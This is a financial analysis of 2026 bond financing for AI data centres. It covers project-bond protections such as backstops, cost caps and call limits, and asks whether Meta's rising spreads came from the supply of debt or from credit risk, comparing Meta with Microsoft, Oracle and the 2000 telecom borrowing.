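Moody's rated the QTS bonds Baa2, eight steps below the AAA that S&P gives Microsoft. Microsoft had promised to pay rent but not to repay the bonds. Even so, orders peaked at $12.5 billion, or 2.7 times the amount sold, and the banks cut the spread by about 25 basis points during the sale. QTS paid the lowest spread of the four, so lenders were evidently willing to give up amortisation for a strong tenant and a shorter loan.

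Lenders may have asked for too little in return. The spread on the QTS bonds later widened to about 170 basis points, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign*.

### Google's promise to pay the rent

A backstop protects lenders against a weak tenant. River Bend's tenant, Fluidstack, rents the site on behalf of the AI company Anthropic, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8's Louisiana data center*. Fluidstack has no credit rating, so lenders would hesitate to rely on it for fifteen years of rent. The law firm King & Spalding explains that Google has promised to cover the rent and related costs if Fluidstack does not pay.

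The promise made an investment-grade rating possible. S&P and Fitch, another rating agency, rated the River Bend bonds BBB-, just above junk, which opened the sale to many more buyers.

Hut 8's next sale suggests that lenders considered Google's backstop almost as good as a lease with a strong tenant, though the comparison is rough. In June, Hut 8 sold bonds for Beacon Point, a Texas site leased directly to a highly rated company. The spread was 20 basis points lower than River Bend's, according to Pulse 2.0's *Hut 8 Closes $4.25 Billion Investment-Grade Bond Offering For Beacon Point*. On River Bend's debt, that difference is worth $6.5 million a year. Clifford Chance warns that the timing and construction terms also differed, so the 20 basis points cannot be attributed to the lease alone.

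Some backstops cover only part of the rent. Others start only when the tenant begins to pay rent, so lenders get no help from the stronger company if the building is never finished. Clifford Chance says that bonds with such backstops tend to be junk.

A backstop also moves the risk to Google without removing it. Google would have to pay when an AI company was in trouble, which might be a bad time for its own business too. A fund that owns both Alphabet's bonds and bonds with a Google backstop is less diversified than it appears. The DESK reports that S&P has begun to adjust hyperscalers' debt for debt-like obligations. Frequent guarantees could therefore eventually affect Google's borrowing costs.

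### Limits on building costs

Even an excellent tenant pays no rent if the data centre is never finished. If costs exceed the budget, the project company needs more money, and lenders must either supply it or end up owning an unfinished data centre. A guaranteed maximum price reduces this risk by making the builder pay for overruns above an agreed amount.

River Bend has a contract of this kind, under which Hut 8 hired a single company, the engineering group Jacobs, to design, build and test the data centre. The protection was especially valuable because the bonds covered 95% of the project's cost, the highest share for any bond of this type, according to the law firm Milbank (2026). The owner contributed only 5%, so a 10% overrun would be twice its stake.

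The builder charges for taking this risk, so the developer pays more even if nothing goes wrong. Lenders depend on the builder being able to absorb a large loss. A price ceiling also does not speed up a connection to the power grid.

Construction risk may help explain why the debt for a data centre in Nevada did not get an investment-grade rating, even with Nvidia as the future tenant. A company backed by the asset manager Tract Capital had raised more than $8 billion since February to build the centre. That debt made up almost a third of all high-yield debt for AI infrastructure in 2026. Grant Nachman, chief investment officer at Shorecliff Asset Management, told Bloomberg that lenders also needed confidence that a borrower could build the site, power it and keep it running.

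### Limits on early repayment

Project bonds are riskiest before the building opens. A borrower that pays 7.5% during construction may be able to borrow at 6% once a tenant is paying rent. If it can repay the original bonds early, the lenders who took the construction risk lose their high interest just as the bonds become safe.

Suppose a bond pays 7.5% and has seventeen years left when the building opens, with the principal due at the end. If lenders then want a 6% return, the bond is worth about $116 for each $100 of principal. If construction goes badly and they want 9%, it is worth about $87. If the company cannot repay early, the lender stands to gain $16 or lose $13. If the company can repay early at $100, the lender still risks the loss but gives up nearly all the gain.

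This was part of one investor's objection to the $14 billion of bonds for Oracle's site in Michigan. A developer will often pay a higher rate at the start to keep the right to refinance, because a fall from 7.5% to 6% would save $210 million a year on $14 billion.

The bonds sold anyway, after months of interrupted negotiations. Pimco took about $10 billion of them, and all buyers paid $98.75 for each $100 of principal, according to The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). The discount raised the yield slightly above the 7.5% coupon. Related Digital (2026) confirmed that funds and accounts managed by Pimco had anchored the debt.

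Pimco had also shaped the deal by matching the length of the debt to Oracle's lease and pressing for terms that favoured investors, according to CRE Daily's *Pimco Dictates Terms on Oracle Data Center Debt Deal*. Yet it accepted bonds that the company could repay early, a risk that another investor had refused. Lenders disagreed about which protections mattered most, or at least about what yield would make up for lacking one.

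### Had lenders become stricter?

Some of these protections were already in place when demand for AI debt was at its strongest, although Bloomberg presented them as something investors had only recently begun to ask for. Beignet's bonds had amortisation, protection against cost overruns and a guarantee from Meta in October 2025, when Meta's own notes attracted record orders.

A change in the type of borrower could explain part of the trend. A small developer with an unrated tenant has always needed more support than Microsoft or Meta. As more of these developers sell bonds, backstops and price ceilings become more common even if lenders' standards stay the same.

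The timing of the leases also makes it hard to link these terms to investor fatigue in April. Clifford Chance says most of the terms that decide a bond's rating are settled when the tenant signs the lease. River Bend already had its lease and Google's backstop before Hut 8 sold the bonds. Hut 8 may have expected lenders to want that support, but the bond buyers did not negotiate it during the sale.

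The Michigan deal is better evidence that lenders had gained bargaining power, because the negotiations were long, one large buyer influenced the terms and at least one other investor refused to take part. The QTS deal is evidence against this, because the company sold bonds without amortisation in the same month and attracted far more orders than it needed. Lenders were more selective about data-centre debt in the spring of 2026, but they had not agreed on a stricter set of terms.

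### What the buyers of Meta's notes received

Meta's notes of 30 April came with almost none of these protections. Meta (2026) lists an amount, a coupon and a due date for each of the six sets of notes, but no collateral, outside guarantor or schedule of instalments. For example, Meta pays only interest on its longest notes until 2066, when the entire $4 billion is due.

The notes are senior and unsecured, like Meta's existing bonds. "Senior" means holders rank ahead of any lenders who have agreed to be paid later. "Unsecured" means holders have no claim on a particular building or other asset. If Meta failed, they would share whatever was available with its other senior unsecured lenders.

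Most of the project-bond protections would make little sense for Meta's notes. Meta can use the money for almost anything, so there is no single construction budget to limit, and there is no tenant for Google to support. Meta still has to pay if one data centre fails, because the notes depend on the whole company. Its advertising business brought in $55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 98% of its revenue.

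Protection against early repayment is the likely exception. The October notes had a make-whole call, and the April notes, issued under the same 2022 indenture, probably have one too. Make-whole calls are standard in investment-grade bonds, so including one would not suggest that buyers had become more demanding.

Amortisation, or repaying the principal in instalments, is the only missing protection that could have helped Meta's lenders. It would have reduced the amount that depends on Meta's condition in the 2050s and 2060s. Large investment-grade companies rarely offer it, and some buyers would not want it. A life insurer with pensions to pay in forty years may prefer to get all its principal back then.

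Protection for project lenders can make Meta's noteholders less safe. If Meta left the Louisiana campus while its value was low, its guarantee might require it to pay billions of dollars to Beignet's owners and lenders. The guarantee begins at $28 billion, more than Meta raised in April. Meta's noteholders could not claim the campus, because Meta owns only 20% of the venture. The number of such guarantees Meta gives matters to them, but the notes do not appear to give them any control over it.

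Buyers who were uneasy about this could place smaller orders, choose the shorter notes or insist on a higher spread. Since the contract terms were much the same as before, any fatigue with Meta's own debt would appear only in the orders and the price.

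## Was the higher price due to the quantity of debt or to Meta's own risk?

The quantity of debt and Meta's own risk probably both raised Meta's borrowing costs, but the evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed in April 2026. By November, Microsoft was borrowing so much more cheaply than Meta that a general surplus of AI debt could not have been the main reason for Meta's high spreads.

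The supply explanation is that Meta and its rivals were selling bonds faster than investors could absorb them, so each sale needed a higher spread even if nobody thought Meta was more likely to default. The credit-risk explanation is that Meta was spending and borrowing more on projects with uncertain returns, so lenders wanted a higher spread to cover the risk of losing money. Bloomberg's word "fatigue" fits the supply explanation better. Pressure from supply should ease when companies sell fewer bonds, whereas doubts about Meta would last until its finances improved.

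### How much of a spread pays for defaults

A simple way to divide a spread is

spread = expected default loss + premium for risk, trading difficulty and supply.

The expected loss is the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that lenders would lose. Suppose a company rated AA- has a 0.05% chance of defaulting in any year, and its lenders would then lose 60%. The expected loss is

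0.05% × 60% = 0.03%, or 3 basis points a year.

Meta's forty-year notes had a spread of 147 basis points in April, so on these assumptions the premium made up the other 144. Even if Meta faced a 0.42% chance of default every year until 2066, the highest annual default rate for investment-grade companies between 1981 and 2019, the expected loss would be only 25 basis points.

Expected losses can't explain much of the increase since October either. If they accounted for all 37 extra basis points on the forty-year notes, Meta's chance of defaulting before 2066 would have had to rise from about 2% to about 23%. A higher spending forecast and another bond sale hardly justify such a large rise.

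Much of the premium also reflects default risk, so we can't conclude by elimination that supply raised the price. Companies tend to default when the rest of an investor's portfolio is doing badly, so lenders want compensation for more than the average loss. They also want more when they are less sure of the chance of default. A lender could still think Meta very unlikely to default but charge more because the range of possible outcomes had widened.

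Economists try to separate these parts statistically. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (2026) uses a method based on Gilchrist and Zakrajšek's 2012 work. For 6,600 dollar-denominated bonds, it estimates how much of each spread is associated with the company's default risk, which it infers from share prices and balance sheets. It also adjusts for trading costs and features such as the bond's maturity. The average of what remains is the excess bond premium, a gauge of how much investors charge for bearing credit risk in general.

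That premium had been negative since 2023 and had recently fallen to its lowest level on record, so lenders in general were unusually relaxed before Meta's April sale.

The OECD also found that default risk had become the largest part of the average spread, but this finding measures something different from the 3 basis points in the example. The OECD's statistical method probably counts as default risk everything that moves with it, including the extra return that investors want for uncertainty. The sample also includes many companies much weaker than Meta.

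Even the premium for trading difficulty may partly reflect default risk. Grass and Ward argue in *Do Corporate Bond Spreads Really Contain Illiquidity Premia?* that the usual measures of trading difficulty depend on how much a bond's price swings, and prices swing more when default is more likely. In their sample, one simple measure of those swings captured 53.7% of the variation in spreads.

### Why buyers can run out of room

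Bond funds usually limit how much they lend to any one company, and the limits are much tighter than in share funds. Even highly rated companies can therefore struggle to find extra buyers when they suddenly sell far more debt, according to *Big Beautiful Bonds* (2026), a post on the fund manager M&G's Bond Vigilantes blog. A $10 billion fund with a 2% limit, for example, can lend at most $200 million to one company. If it bought $150 million of Meta's notes in October, it could buy only $50 million more in April, however safe its manager thought Meta was. The banks would then have to turn to investors who owned less Meta debt, some of whom had presumably stayed away because they wanted a higher spread.

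According to figures in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI-related debt an issuer problem or a concern for broader credit*, Meta sold $55 billion of bonds within six months, and its October sale alone made up more than a fifth of that month's new investment-grade debt. The fund manager considered such borrowing rational and not a sign of financial strain, but thought that so much supply from one company could still affect prices.

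Long notes use up more of a fund's capacity for risk than short ones, because their prices move further when yields change. A one-basis-point rise in yield lowers the value of $10 million of Meta's forty-year notes by about $14,000, compared with roughly $4,400 for five-year notes. The $4 billion of forty-year notes therefore carried about as much price risk as $13 billion of five-year notes. According to Professional Paraplanner's *How AI's biggest names are reshaping investment grade credit*, Goldman Sachs ranked companies in the American investment-grade market by this kind of risk at the start of May 2026, with Oracle first and Meta eighth, up from 51st a year before.

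Life insurers and pension funds are the natural buyers of very long bonds because they have to make payments decades ahead. Hyperscalers were relying heavily on these buyers. In August, BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) reported that hyperscalers accounted for around 4% of all outstanding investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds of thirty years or more. MetLife's *2026 investment grade credit outlook* said the average maturity of new investment-grade bonds had risen from 10 years to 13 in the last quarter of 2025, and warned that supply might outpace demand for the first time since 2022.

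Bond indexes work partly in the other direction, because they weight each company by the amount of debt it has. When a company borrows more, its weight rises, and funds that copy the index have to buy more of its bonds. Aviva Investors' *AI boom highlights a flawed bond market* (2026) warns of a loop in which new debt creates demand for itself this way. Active managers are also under some pressure to buy, since owning no hyperscaler bonds means betting against a large part of the index. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* (2026) describes owning these bonds in some form as almost unavoidable.

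However, these extra buyers buy only after the sale. IFR notes that passive bond funds do not take part in new issues, so the banks still depend on investors who can decline to buy. A passive fund without new money also has to sell other holdings to buy the new bonds, which can lower the price of other companies' bonds.

The pressure was likely to grow. The fund manager L&G estimated in Asian Private Banker's *Reshaping returns* (2026) that five large technology companies would grow from 2% to about 7% of the global investment-grade index by 2030 if they funded a quarter of their expected AI spending with investment-grade bonds. Damien Hill, who co-manages a BNY bond fund, told Trustnet that many investors would dislike that much concentration and want more diversified portfolios. Investors who expect years of heavy supply have a reason to hold out for higher yields now, because later bonds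 may be cheaper.

Still, most investors had room to buy more debt by the summer. BNY's holdings data showed that insurers had added $18 billion of American investment-grade debt in 2026 and asset managers $12 billion, while foreign holdings had fallen by about $1 billion. High Treasury yields were attracting these buyers even though average spreads were close to their lowest since the Covid crisis.

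### Telecom bonds in 2000

The closest precedent is the borrowing by European telephone companies around 2000 to pay for mobile-phone licences. Between October 1999 and July 2001, they added more than €175 billion of debt to the €60 billion they already owed. Newman and Rierson (2004) used this period in *Illiquidity Spillovers* to measure how one company's bond sale affects other companies' bonds.

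The study covers twelve companies and 1,889 weekly observations of spreads. It leaves out newly issued bonds because a company might deliberately price a large sale cheaply. It estimates how spreads on existing bonds changed in the weeks before and after each sale, allowing for changes in share prices, interest rates and how close each company was to default.

The largest sale in the data was Deutsche Telekom's, which raised €15.5 billion in June 2000. Newman and Rierson estimate that the sale increased spreads on other telecom bonds by about 10 basis points in the week it took place. Half of the effect had faded after about 15 business days. At its peak, the effect lowered the value of €100 billion of existing telecom debt by €273 million. Newly issued bonds had an additional spread, which started at about 14 basis points and also shrank.

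Their explanation is that banks and other dealers initially absorb part of a large sale and need time to find long-term owners for it. While dealers hold more telecom bonds than they want, they pay less for additional ones.

Applied to Meta, these numbers leave a large part of the April increase unexplained. The pressure from its own October sale would have disappeared long before April. Suppose instead that a hyperscaler sale raised spreads by 10 basis points every month, which is roughly how often such sales came in early 2026. With half of each effect fading in 15 business days, the effects would build up to

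10 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(21/15)) ≈ 16 basis points

just after each sale, and fall to about 6 before the next. Meta's long-term spreads had risen by more than twice that maximum. The estimate is generous too, since October's spreads would already have included some pressure from Oracle's September sale. And in the telecom data, sales by companies rated A3 or higher moved other bonds by about 7 basis points on the same scale, compared with 16 for weaker companies. Meta belonged comfortably in the stronger group.

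The telecom study is an imperfect comparison because it measures a temporary backlog at dealers, while a lasting shortage of investors with room for more Meta debt could have a larger and more permanent effect. In August 2026, BNY reported that dealers had sold more corporate bonds than they held, so they had no overall backlog at that point. BNY thought this could mean that dealers lacked capacity or expected more sales. The figures cover all corporate bonds, though, so dealers could still have had a surplus of hyperscaler debt.

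Newman and Rierson also had to rule out that bond sales frightened investors by revealing bad news. Their main evidence was that the effect faded, remained after they allowed for share prices, and peaked when the bonds were sold rather than when the company announced its plans, often weeks earlier. The timing argument does not work for Meta because it raised its spending forecast one evening and sold bonds the next day.

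Supply and credit risk also rose together during the telecom boom, as companies borrowed more and became weaker. The median rating of the bonds in the study fell from Aa3 (Meta's rating in April 2026) in the first half of the period to A2 in the second. Supply also had a larger effect in the second half, when a sale the size of Deutsche Telekom's moved spreads by 13 basis points, compared with 9 in the first.

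Research on other large bond sales gives some support to the supply explanation. In *Liquidity and price pressure in the corporate bond market*, Adelson and Wang (2021) found that very large bonds are easier to trade than smaller ones, which should lower borrowing costs. Yet these bonds paid higher spreads than those of similar companies, and the borrowers' existing bonds also showed signs of price pressure.

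Larger bonds do not always carry higher interest rates. NBER's *The Rise of $500 Million Bond Offerings by Emerging-Market Firms* (2019) describes a study in which companies in emerging markets paid lower interest on bonds of $500 million or more. A larger bond probably helps a little-known company reach big foreign funds. Meta's smallest April note was four times the $500 million threshold, but every large bond fund already knew the company.

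### Long notes and short notes

Under both explanations, spreads should rise most on Meta's longest notes. Few institutions want forty-year bonds, so heavy supply should raise spreads on those bonds first. Investors who lend until 2066 also have the most to lose if Meta's investments fail. In April the five-year spread rose by 3 basis points and the forty-year spread by 37, but this does little to show which explanation is right.

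Other companies' long bonds are a more useful comparison. Their average spread had hardly moved since October, so insurers and pension funds had not generally become unwilling to lend for decades. Any shortage of room in investors' portfolios must have been specific to the debt of Meta or the hyperscalers. According to BNY, most other companies could choose when and for how long to borrow, and they were avoiding very long bonds because these had become expensive to issue. Other sectors were therefore selling fewer long bonds while the hyperscalers were selling more, which might explain why a shortage would not have affected them.

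The pattern changed after April, as Meta's five-year spread rose from 53 basis points to 110 by early November. The rise could reflect worse credit risk or funds reaching their limits on Meta debt of every maturity, but a shortage of buyers for very long bonds can't explain it.

Meta's long-term debt remained the more expensive. In *Supersize Me!*, Valle (2026) counted fourteen non-financial corporate bond sales of $20 billion or more since the start of 2025, eleven of them connected with AI or hyperscalers. In November, Valle's employer, the investment consultancy Marquette Associates, published a chart showing that Meta's yields at the longest maturities were approaching the average for companies rated BB, which is a junk rating.

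### Did other hyperscalers' bonds suffer too?

Spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had begun to rise well before April. The average spread on a basket that included Meta's bonds rose from 50 basis points in September 2025 to 78 in mid-November, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said investors had only just realised that public markets would have to finance the AI boom. MNI regarded the widening in Meta's spreads that autumn as "technically driven", meaning that it came from supply and not from any decline in Meta's credit. MNI did not say the same of Oracle, whose cash flow was weaker.

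Part of what Meta paid in April was therefore probably a premium that investors demanded from all hyperscalers. That premium need not have come from the supply of debt, because these companies had all made the same bet on AI, and news that makes the bet look worse should raise all their spreads together. In July 2026, for example, an aggressive spending forecast from Google helped push down the prices of Microsoft's and Amazon's bonds, the Hindustan Times reported. The forecast meant more bonds to come and also more money at risk if AI disappointed.

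A better way to isolate the effect of supply is to compare bonds that the same company has issued in different currencies, since a default would affect both sets of lenders. Pimco did this for Amazon and Alphabet's dollar and euro bonds in an August article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Spreads on the dollar bonds had risen more than those on the euro bonds, and the difference was still near its widest in months.

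Hyperscalers had also issued much more debt in dollars than in euros. They had added a net $120 billion to the main dollar index in 2026 and €22 billion to the main euro index. They made up nearly 5% of the dollar index and 1.2% of the euro index. Pimco concluded that supply pressure and investor fatigue were stronger in the dollar market.

This is the clearest evidence that the quantity of debt mattered, but it concerns Amazon and Alphabet, which were stronger borrowers than Meta. It also measures only the difference between the dollar and euro markets, so it excludes any worry about the companies that affected both equally.

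Spreads on euro bonds from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also began to rise on news of higher AI spending and further bond sales, while other companies' spreads stayed stable, according to *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), an August blog post by European Central Bank staff. The post attributes the rise to both the extra supply and greater uncertainty about the hyperscalers' earnings. Since hyperscalers were still only about 1% of the euro market, investors' lack of room for more of their debt is a less convincing explanation there than in dollars.

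Meta's data-centre projects provide a second comparison. In July investors bought $12.55 billion of bonds for a site in El Paso, Texas, at a yield of 7.5%. Bonds for the Louisiana campus, which carry a similar guarantee from Meta, yielded about half a percentage point less that day, according to the Hindustan Times. A change in Meta's creditworthiness should affect both, so much of the gap probably arose because investors wanted a higher yield to take on another large block of debt. Some of it may be due to differences between the projects, such as how much of each site remained to be built.

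### Default swaps and bonds

Credit default swaps should help separate the effect of supply from that of credit risk, because selling insurance against a company's default does not require buying its bonds. If investors have too many Meta bonds but think the company is as safe as before, the bond spread should rise above the price of the swap. If they think default has become more likely, both should rise.

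S&P Global's *Not All Investment-Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026), published two weeks before the April sale, made this comparison for five-year debt. Meta's bond spread was persistently higher than the price of its swap, by up to 37 basis points. That gap could reflect extra yield that investors demanded because of the supply of bonds or the difficulty of trading them. But the gap was fairly stable, and the bond spread and swap price generally moved in the same direction, as they would if changes in credit risk caused most of the movement. Oracle's gap varied about twice as much, and at times its swap cost more than the bond spread.

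This tells us little about the notes of twenty years and longer, on which Meta's costs rose most.

Swap prices also reflect more than default risk. Meta's swaps had barely traded a year earlier, and by February 2026 outstanding contracts came to $687 million, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in UNN's *AI arms race sparks credit derivatives boom among tech giants* (2026). That was little more than 1% of Meta's bonds. Banks that had lent for data centres were buying swaps as protection until they could pass the loans on to other investors. In such a small market, this hedging means that more AI debt can push up swap prices as well as bond spreads.

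*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis published in March by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the prices of hyperscalers' swaps had risen most for the companies with lower ratings. It attributed this to both the volume of debt and doubts about whether the projects would be profitable. Supply alone would not easily explain why ratings mattered so much, although the weaker companies may also have been borrowing more.

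By late October, trading in 2026 of swaps on the ten biggest hyperscalers and chipmakers had reached $176 billion, more than eight times as much as the year before. Two events that week, which Business Standard reported from a Bloomberg story, show why the explanations are so hard to separate. Alphabet's swaps rose about 5 basis points to 84 after disappointing results, which had more to do with its business than with the number of bonds on sale. Oracle's swaps fell the most in almost nine months when it said it would raise only $20 billion more over the next several years. That meant fewer bonds for investors to absorb, but also less debt for Oracle to repay.

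Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management, who in April had expected demand to hold, now blamed the rise in technology spreads on both too many bonds and weaker finances. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence focused on what lenders would lose if AI investments failed. Aviva Investors was less worried about default. It thought the established technology companies would survive even if they never earned back what they spent on AI, because they were paying for much of it out of their own cash flow.

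### Meta and Microsoft at equal maturities

Microsoft and Meta sold dollar notes five days apart in the autumn of 2026, with the same five due years. *Meta Anleihe* sets out the spreads, in basis points:

| Due | Microsoft, late October | Meta, early November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 45 | 110 | 65 |
| 2033 | 55 | 145 | 90 |
| 2036 | 65 | 160 | 95 |
| 2046 | 85 | 200 | 115 |
| 2056 | 95 | 220 | 125 |

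Meta and Microsoft faced nearly the same market, both were spending heavily on AI, and their notes had the same maturities. If investors had simply been tired of AI debt, Microsoft should have paid a similar penalty, but it borrowed for thirty years at a lower spread than Meta paid for five.

Credit ratings explain part of the difference. Microsoft has the highest possible rating from both Moody's and S&P, three steps above Meta's, and S&P had also put Meta's rating on a negative outlook between the two sales. But the gap in ratings seems too small to explain the whole difference. The gap between AA and BBB is much larger, yet in April the average spread on bonds of more than ten years was only 49 basis points higher for companies rated BBB than for those rated AA. The difference between Meta's and Microsoft's spreads on thirty-year notes was more than twice that.

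Oracle paid a coupon of 8.65% on notes due in 2046, compared with 7.35% for Meta and 6.15% for Microsoft. Meta's coupon was roughly halfway between theirs, even though S&P rated Meta six steps above Oracle. The dates and Treasury yields behind the coupons may differ slightly, but investors were clearly treating Meta as a riskier borrower than its rating implied.

The comparison with Microsoft does not show whether investors did so because of Meta's prospects or because they already owned so much of its debt. Microsoft had borrowed much less in the bond market, so funds would have had more room under their limits for its bonds than for Meta's. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve*, written before Microsoft's autumn sale, described Microsoft as the only hyperscaler that had yet to fund its 2026 and 2027 investment with long-term bonds.

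For a single company the two causes are also linked, because each bond Meta sells takes up room in investors' portfolios and adds to the debt it must repay from the same advertising business. A fund that refuses more Meta notes because it has reached its limit on the company's debt is partly responding to credit risk, since the limit exists to protect the fund if Meta fails.

The November prices are also an unreliable guide to how investors judged Meta's risk in April, when S&P still had a stable outlook on the company and its free cash flow was still clearly positive. Meta paid only 10 basis points more on its five-year notes in April than the average AA-rated company, so investors had little doubt about its ability to repay in the near term. By November, they were charging Meta more than twice what Microsoft paid, even for five-year debt.

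## Did the fatigue last, and did it slow the borrowing?

The investor reluctance Bloomberg described in April became much stronger in July and remained in early December. By November, Meta was paying a spread over Treasuries 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points higher than in April. The hyperscalers sold fewer bonds for several months and began to raise money in other ways, but they kept spending more on data centres.

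### Weak orders in July

Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in early July and received final orders for only 1.6 times that amount, according to The Business Times' *BlackRock gets soft demand for bond sale after AI debt sell-off* (2026), a Bloomberg story. In March, Amazon's final orders were 3.2 times the amount sold, and in November 2025 they were 2.7 times. The July sale was also about a third smaller than March's, so it should have been easier to fill.

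Later that month Sopaipilla Investor, a company tied to the fund manager BlackRock, offered $12.3 billion of bonds for the data-centre campus in El Paso, Texas, that Meta will lease. Final orders were $20 billion, again 1.6 times the amount on sale. S&P rated the bonds A+, the same as the similar Beignet bonds for Meta's Louisiana site. But Sopaipilla paid about 2.875 percentage points over Treasuries, compared with the 2.25 points Beignet had paid nine months earlier.

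Sopaipilla's banks settled on roughly the spread they had discussed with investors beforehand, about 2.875 points, without the usual cut. They evidently had too few orders to risk losing any.

Part of the weakness had other causes. Alphabet had just raised its spending forecast, and oil prices were surging because of the war in Iran. But Alphabet's forecast doesn't explain the thin order book for Amazon's sale, which came before the announcement. The Business Times attributed the thin order book to the number of very large sales by technology companies.

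Lenders still supplied all the money. Neha Khoda, head of US credit strategy at Bank of America, told the Wall Street Journal that the market expected construction to continue, "just at a higher price point" (story carried by the Hindustan Times).

### How the older bonds traded

By late July the spread on Meta's April notes due in 2046 had widened from 122 basis points to about 152. That increase alone lowers the price of a twenty-year note by about 3%.

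The Beignet bonds suggest that most of the damage was recent. Their spread was then about 2.5 percentage points, but it had widened by more than half a point in July, so it must have been below 2 points at the start of the month. Investors in Meta's best-known data-centre project were therefore accepting a lower spread at the end of June than when Beignet first sold the bonds in October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with fatigue that grew steadily from April.

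In September the Beignet bonds fell to a record low of 94.4 cents on the dollar, according to Protos' *Meta's AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (2026). They had traded as high as 110 soon after the sale. On the same day, Meta's shares rose as much as 9% after it launched its Muse agent. Protos interprets this as a disagreement between shareholders and lenders about Meta. That may be right, but Treasury yields had also risen during the year, so the record low overstates how much lenders' opinion of Meta had changed.

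Default swaps are a better guide, since Treasury yields affect them far less. The cost of insuring Meta's debt set a record on the day of the April sale. On 22 October it reached a new high of 114.79 basis points, according to a Reuters story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. It rose 7.6 basis points that day, on course for its largest daily rise since at least 2025. Meta had just raised the low end of its spending forecast for the second time since April and reported its first negative free cash flow since 2012.

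Twelve days later Meta sold five-year notes at a spread of 110 basis points, slightly less than the swap cost. In the spring its five-year bonds had consistently paid more than the swap cost. A growing surplus of Meta bonds should have widened that gap. The gap instead disappeared, which suggests that fear of default had risen at least as much as pressure from supply. The comparison is rough, because banks were also buying swaps to hedge their data-centre loans.

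### Meta's November dollar notes

Meta sold $15 billion of dollar notes on Tuesday 3 November. The sale included five of the six maturities offered in April, so the two sales can be compared directly. The November terms and both sets of coupons come from *Meta Anleihe* and a companion report on the same German site. Spreads are in basis points.

| Due | April amount | April coupon | April spread | November amount | November coupon | November spread | Change in spread |
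|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $3bn | 4.550% | 53 | $3.25bn | 5.850% | 110 | +57 |
| 2033 | $2bn | 4.875% | 68 | $3.25bn | 6.250% | 145 | +77 |
| 2036 | $6bn | 5.250% | 90 | $4bn | 6.550% | 160 | +70 |
| 2046 | $4bn | 6.200% | 122 | $1.75bn | 7.350% | 200 | +78 |
| 2056 | $6bn | 6.300% | 132 | $2.75bn | 7.500% | 220 | +88 |

Between October 2025 and April 2026, almost all of the increase in spreads had been on notes of twenty years and longer. This time every spread rose by more than 50 basis points. The average increase, weighted by the amounts sold, was 73 basis points, more than three times the 23 basis points of the previous six months.

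Meta will pay about $990 million a year on these notes. At April's coupons they would have cost about $798 million. The part of the difference that comes from wider spreads is

(3.25 × 57 + 3.25 × 77 + 4 × 70 + 1.75 × 78 + 2.75 × 88) × $100,000 ≈ $109 million,

and the remaining $83 million or so comes from higher Treasury yields. In April, Treasuries had been responsible for more than half of the increase.

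Other companies' borrowing costs had risen too, but by less. According to the German-language report *KI-Anleihen* (2026), Bank of America analyst Yuri Seliger estimated in early November that spreads on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had widened by about 50 basis points in 2026, compared with about 20 for highly rated industrial companies with no link to AI. Even if all of that 20-point rise came after April, it would explain less than a third of the 70-point rise on Meta's ten-year notes.

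Orders, however, were about as strong as in April relative to the size of the sale. They peaked at $58 billion, 40% less than in April, but Meta was also selling 40% less debt, so orders were about 3.9 times the amount on sale, compared with 3.8 times in April.

A cover ratio of 3.9 was about average for big technology companies' dollar sales at their peak in 2026, according to *Meta發歐元債 認購火熱* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But Meta had to offer far more interest than six months earlier to attract the same number of orders per bond, a change the cover ratio doesn't show. At April's spreads, the order book would surely have been much smaller.

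The banks also narrowed the spread less than in April. They opened the 2056 notes at a spread of 2.5 percentage points and finished at 2.2, according to CoinGape's *Meta Launches First Ever Euro Denominated Bond Offering*. That 12% cut compares with up to 18% on April's longest notes.

The peak orders also do not show that the market had recovered from July, because Amazon's ratio of 1.6 was based on final orders. If Meta's buyers had withdrawn half of their orders, as Amazon's buyers did in November 2025, Meta's final ratio would have been 1.9.

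The new prices meant losses for earlier buyers. If April's thirty-year notes traded at the same yield as November's, each $100 of face value was worth about $85.50, and the owners had received just over $3 in interest. Investors who bought in October 2025 had similar losses by April. A fund manager who has lost money on two large Meta sales in a row has good reason to ask for a higher yield at the next one, even without new doubts about the company.

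### Record orders in euros

The next day Meta sold €9 billion of notes in six parts, its first bonds outside the United States. According to *Meta Platforms* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, orders reached €53 billion, beating the record of €31 billion for a corporate bond sale in Europe, set by the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev in 2016. A later version of the same Bloomberg story, in Newmoney's *Meta* (2026), put the total above €62 billion. Orders were therefore about 5.9 to 6.9 times the amount sold.

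Meta had offered investors attractive terms. Banks price euro bonds as a spread over mid-swaps, the midpoint of the fixed rates they quote for exchanging floating interest payments for fixed ones. Meta paid 135 basis points over mid-swaps on its notes of just over six years. Two days earlier, Alphabet had paid 90 basis points on six-year notes. Across all maturities, Meta's spread was about 1.4 times Alphabet's.

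According to The Straits Times' *Meta sells first bonds in euros, raises €9 billion*, Alphabet's sale drew more than €17 billion of orders for €6 billion of bonds, or about 2.8 times the amount on sale. Meta, which lenders trusted less, drew at least twice as many orders relative to the size of its sale, just as Oracle had attracted more orders than Alphabet in February. Alex Temple, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said the notes were so cheap for Meta's rating that it was difficult not to take part, but he remained cautious because of how much the company would need to raise in 2027.

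Two further signs suggest that the price was generous. The banks cut all six spreads by another 5 basis points after fixing them, an unusual step that saves Meta about €4.5 million a year. Even so, all six notes were trading above their issue price on 5 November, according to another report, *Meta Anleihe*.

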